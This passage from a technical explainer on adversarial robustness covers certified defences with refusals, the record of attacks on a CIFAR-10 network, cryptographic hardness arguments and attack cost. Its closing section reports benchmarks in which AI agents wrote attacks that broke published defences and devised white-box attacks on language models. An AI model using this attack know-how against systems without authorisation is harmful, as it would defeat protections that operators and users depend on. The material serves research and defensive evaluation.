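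A certificate covers only its own threat model, so a certified accuracy of 32.24% at 8/255 guarantees nothing about rotations or larger changes. The proof may also contain a mistake, or assume exact arithmetic when the computer actually rounds, so a tester should attack the certified inputs as well. If an attack succeeds on one of them within the limit, either the certificate or the attack code is wrong.

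### What a model that can refuse can certify

For a model with a reject option, the natural guarantee is that every permitted version of an image gets either the right label or a refusal. For CCAT, it is enough to show that no wrong class can reach the confidence threshold τ. If bound propagation shows that each logit z_k lies between l_k and u_k, then

$$p_k\le\frac{e^{u_k}}{e^{u_k}+\sum_{j\ne k}e^{l_j}}$$

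With ten classes and all logits between −1 and 1, no class can have a probability above about 45%, which is below the threshold of about 60% on SVHN. With logits between −1.5 and 1.5, the bound rises to 69% and the proof fails. CCAT's logits change a lot between the clean image, where the network is confident, and the flat region around it, so a single range for the whole region would probably be too wide. Stutz and colleagues did not offer a certificate, so CCAT's robust error has no proven upper limit.

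A general method can also turn an ordinary certificate into one with a reject option. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) analyses a classifier that refuses any input too close to its decision boundary. In practice, the system could refuse every input that it can't certify at ε/2. Suppose it certifies a clean image x as a cat, and an attacker changes x to x′, at most ε away. The point halfway between them is within ε/2 of both, so the certificate for x guarantees that the classifier labels that point a cat. If the system also certifies x′, then x′ must have the same label as the halfway point, so it is classified as a cat too. Otherwise the system refuses x′.

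The guarantee thus covers changes twice as large as the original certificate does. Applied to the certified network above, the rule would correctly label 32.24% of test images when unaltered, and would either label them correctly or refuse them under any change up to 16/255. The system would refuse most other clean images. Tramèr proved a converse in 2022, that unlimited computation can turn a right-or-refuse guarantee at ε into an ordinary one at ε/2. Allowing refusals can therefore at most double the size of the changes covered.

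Chen and colleagues also show that a right-or-refuse measure, which counts every refusal as a success, can overstate a model's robustness. On MNIST with an L-infinity limit of 0.4, CCAT scored 75.5% on this measure under their attacks. But for 99.3% of test images, it refused at least one version changed by 0.02 or less. The researchers recommend setting two limits and counting a refusal as an error for changes up to the smaller limit, but not for changes between the two. The smaller limit matters in systems such as self-driving cars, where a refusal to classify a road sign may require a person to step in.

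Chen and colleagues report that in 2021 Sheikholeslami and colleagues adapted existing certified defences so that the model could either classify an input or flag it as an attack. This improved certified robustness, especially against large changes to the input. A model with a reject option can therefore be certified, but designers have to build it for that.

### Years of attack

The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues has the longest record of failed attacks. *cifar10 challenge* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) describes the public contest in which they invited researchers to attack it. Entrants submitted altered versions of all 10,000 test images, and the organisers checked that each stayed within 8/255 of the original before measuring the network's accuracy.

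At first the organisers kept the weights secret, so attackers had to transfer images from other networks. The organisers' own best transfer attack left an accuracy of 63.39%. They published the weights in December 2017, and the record of white-box attacks begins then.

| Attack | Date | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| Single step | December 2017 | 55.55% |
| PGD, 20 steps | December 2017 | 47.04% |
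| PGD, 20 steps, 10 restarts | August 2018 | 45.21% |
| Distributionally Adversarial Attack, a relative of PGD | August 2018 | 44.71% |
| AutoAttack | 2020 | 44.04% |

The last figure comes from RobustBench, which still listed it in April 2026 as the network's lowest known accuracy. Over more than eight years, the measured accuracy fell by 3 points, or about 6% of the original figure. Mądry and colleagues had conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better than PGD, and so far they have been right.

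Defences with masked gradients lost far more. K-Winners-Take-All lost 86% of its reported accuracy, the network with the Max-Mahalanobis loss lost all of its reported accuracy, and Fort and Lakshminarayanan's ensemble lost over 80% of its AutoAttack score on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training's reported accuracy was lower than that of some of these defences, but it was nearly correct.

Later adversarially trained networks show the same stability. RobustBench lists eleven that were tested with another strong attack, MultiTargeted, in addition to AutoAttack. The extra attack lowered their accuracy by between 0.01 and 0.13 points. RobustBench also lists three networks built by adding a component to an adversarially trained network, and these behaved very differently.

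| Component added | Network without it | With it, AutoAttack | With it, best attack known |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on the leading network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, on another network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Neural ODE block | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

MeanSparse flattens small variations in a network's internal signals. The neural ODE block passes those signals through a differential equation designed to settle into a stable state. Under AutoAttack, each addition seemed to increase robustness by between 1 and almost 5 points. But all three networks were slightly less robust than they would have been without the addition when the attacks used BPDA on MeanSparse, or transferred images from the original network to the one with the ODE block. This is a strong reason to test any new component separately from the adversarial training underneath it.

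The leading network, a very large one that Bartoldson and colleagues trained in 2024 with 300 million extra synthetic images, has a shorter testing record. Its robust accuracy of 73.71% was measured with AutoAttack alone. But the network has no added component, and the stability of similar networks' scores suggests that its true robust accuracy is not much lower.

This evidence is inductive, and its strength depends on who tried to break the network and how. Mądry and colleagues' network is simple, its weights are public, and anyone who developed a new attack had a reason to try it there. CCAT has received much less scrutiny, and the failure of standard attacks with unsuitable objectives is almost no evidence that it is robust.

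### When cryptography makes an attack infeasible

An attacker could recover a message encrypted with a short key by trying every key, but a 128-bit key has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values. A cryptographer also has to rule out shortcuts, and does so with a reduction, which is a proof that anyone who could break the system efficiently could also efficiently solve a problem that researchers believe is hard. If that problem is hard, no efficient attack can succeed.

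Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, gave the first proof that robustness can rely on limits to the attacker's computation. They define this robustness using a game in which the defender trains a classifier and draws a fresh test input, and the attacker may change a limited number of the input's bits. The attacker wins if the classifier gives a wrong label without rejecting the input. The classifier is computationally robust if no efficient attacker can win much more often than the classifier errs on unaltered inputs.

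Their construction uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and nobody without the secret key can feasibly forge one.

1. Take any classifier that has adversarial examples.
2. Attach to each input a short signature of that input, and the public key needed to check it.
3. Store the public key in an error-correcting code, so that an attacker cannot replace it by changing only a few bits.
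4. When an input arrives, recover the public key and check the signature. Reject the input if the check fails, and otherwise run the original classifier.

An attacker can still find a small change that fools the original classifier, but the altered input then needs a new signature. A valid signature exists and is short enough to fit within the limit. To find it, the attacker must either forge a signature or try all the possibilities.

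Suppose the original classifier misclassifies 5% of clean inputs, and 90% of inputs have an adversarial example that differs in 10 bits. Signatures have 300 bits, and the code tolerates 2,000 changed bits. An attacker with unlimited computation can then succeed on 90% of inputs by changing at most 310 bits, while an attacker limited to feasible computation can succeed on barely more than 5%, even by changing 2,000 bits.

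The proof assumes that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, exist. To keep the signatures short enough, it needs a strong version of this assumption, in which reversing the function takes exponential time. Garg and colleagues give a second construction that needs no reject option. Its classifier has two labels and makes almost no errors against efficient attackers, but an attacker with unlimited computation can make it wrong about half the time.

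The first construction requires inputs that are already signed. Photographs usually aren't, and a signature added by the camera would not help if someone had already put stickers on the stop sign. The system would also reject a picture after harmless compression, since that changes the signed bits. Most of the protection comes from checking the input's source, and the classifier itself is no better than before. Garg and colleagues leave open whether anything similar is possible for ordinary image classification.

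They also prove a result in the other direction. If efficient attackers succeed noticeably less often than unlimited ones on data that can be generated efficiently, then there is an efficient way to generate logical puzzles that almost always have a solution, but whose solutions no efficient algorithm can find. Anyone who claims that a defence has many adversarial examples that no efficient attacker could find is therefore claiming that it contains a hard problem of the kind cryptographers look for. Nobody has identified such a problem in CCAT, and a slow run of PGD is very weak evidence for one.

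### Hardness that falls on the defender

*Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan, 2019) also uses cryptography, but in its constructions the defender has to solve the computationally hard problem.

In an example by Bubeck and colleagues, each input has a first bit that gives the label, followed by a long string. For one class the string is truly random, and for the other it comes from a pseudorandom generator, a program whose output no efficient algorithm can distinguish from random without knowing a secret. Reading the first bit classifies every clean input correctly. But if an attacker overwrites that bit, the defender must tell the two kinds of string apart. Someone who knows the secret can do this, but no efficient learning algorithm can learn to do it from examples.

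In this example, the efficient robust classifier tolerates only a constant number of changed bits. Degwekar and colleagues use error-correcting codes to construct tasks where such a classifier tolerates changes to an eighth of the bits but is still infeasible to learn. They assume only that one-way functions exist. They also construct tasks where robust classification is possible with unlimited computation but not efficiently. This result assumes that some function is hard to compute on typical inputs, but it needs no cryptographic assumption.

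In all these tasks, an efficient attacker can find the harmful changes, so the results don't support the idea that a slow attack indicates robustness. They explain why robust networks might be hard to train even where they exist.

The "win-win" in the title is a converse result, that any task with an efficient robust classifier that is infeasible to learn would provide a one-way function, and so new cryptography. The result covers only a strict form of hardness, in which one efficient attacker defeats every classifier that an efficient algorithm can learn. Degwekar and colleagues would find it very surprising if natural tasks such as recognising images provided one-way functions. They suggest, as an optimistic reading, that efficient training methods for robust image classifiers exist and that researchers haven't found them yet.

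### Why NP-hard verification does not help a defence

Designers sometimes appeal to a different hardness result. For networks that use the common ReLU function, deciding exactly whether an input has an adversarial example within a given limit is NP-hard. A network can encode a logical formula so that an adversarial example exists exactly when the formula has a solution. A fast method that worked for every network could therefore be used to solve every problem in the class NP quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

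This result is about the hardest networks that anyone could construct, and it doesn't imply that a particular trained network is among them. It also covers ordinary undefended networks, which standard attacks break easily. Cryptography needs a stronger guarantee, that almost every randomly generated case is hard, because a cipher that is secure for only a few keys is useless.

An attacker also has an easier task than a verifier. The verifier must reach an answer for every input, and if an input has no adversarial example, the proof has to cover the whole permitted region. The attacker only needs to find one adversarial example for an input that has some, and can move on if an input proves difficult. NP-hardness explains why exact certificates are rare for large networks, but it is not evidence that a defence without one is robust.

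### Attack cost as practical protection

Even without a proof of robustness, making a system harder to attack can protect it in use. An attacker who can only send images to an online service may need thousands of queries per image, and over 100,000 if the service returns only labels. If the service allows each account 100 queries a day, a 5,000-query attack from one account takes 50 days, and the operator may notice thousands of nearly identical images. Keeping the weights secret also helped in the contest, where the organisers' attacks left 63% accuracy before the weights were published and 47% afterward.

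A defence that raises the number of queries an attack needs may be worth using alongside others, particularly if success is worth little to the attacker. But the protection depends on query limits, monitoring and secrecy together, and it disappears if someone steals the weights or trains a good imitation of the model.

The extra computation an attack needs is also usually small in absolute terms. On SVHN, PGD needed about 1,000 iterations to make real progress against CCAT, while 40 already worked fairly well against ordinary adversarial training. That is a factor of 25, and a cryptographer would want at least 10³⁰. At 1,000 gradients per second, the attack on CCAT takes one second per image instead of 0.04 seconds. Even the strongest attack on Fort and Lakshminarayanan's ensemble, which used 40,000 gradients per image, would take 40 seconds.

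The computation needed for a successful attack can also drop suddenly. Three steps with the right objective were more effective against DUCAT than AutoAttack's thousands, and no defender could have predicted this from the iteration count. An encryption system can also fail suddenly, but it rests on a hardness assumption that many people have tested.

The work that goes into an attack can often be reused. One altered image may fool every device that runs the same network, and may also fool similar networks. Someone who works out how to attack a defence can publish the code, and the next attacker then needs only computing time. In most cases so far, human effort has been a large part of what an attack required, and that effort is needed only once.

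### Attacks written by AI agents

Human effort is also becoming less necessary to break defences. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could do it by themselves, using 51 working implementations of published defences and 24 simplified versions from a self-study course. An agent received the defence's code and 1,000 images, and had to alter the images within the limit so that the defence's accuracy fell below half of its accuracy on clean images.

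The agent worked through four stages, which show where it got stuck. The figures are for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which did best on the published defences in this first version of the study.

| Stage | Defences completed, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the defence on an image and get its output | 31 |
| Make the defence differentiable | 22 |
| Carry out a useful single-step attack | 13 |
| Extend it to PGD and break the defence | 11 |

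Many of the agents' failures had nothing to do with robustness. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, because the models kept calling functions that version lacks. Obfuscated gradients also stopped the agents, which never found the right repair. In one case the agent replaced a step that had no derivative with an invented gradient, the sum of the pixel values, which was nonzero but useless. Running the models cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence.

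In the final version of their study (July 2025), Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the published defences, while the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 13%. All the agents together broke 37% of the published defences and 87% of the simplified ones. Not all of these successes are definitive, because the researchers may have used simplified versions or poor settings for some defences. Models have improved greatly since then, so the figures probably understate what agents can do now.

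Agents have also begun to improve the attack methods. In *Claudini* (2026), they devised white-box attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods under a fixed computing budget. A designer who relies on the human effort needed to break a defence should expect agents to replace that effort for a few dollars of computing. Designers can also give an agent their code before publication and ask it to break the defence, for the same few dollars.
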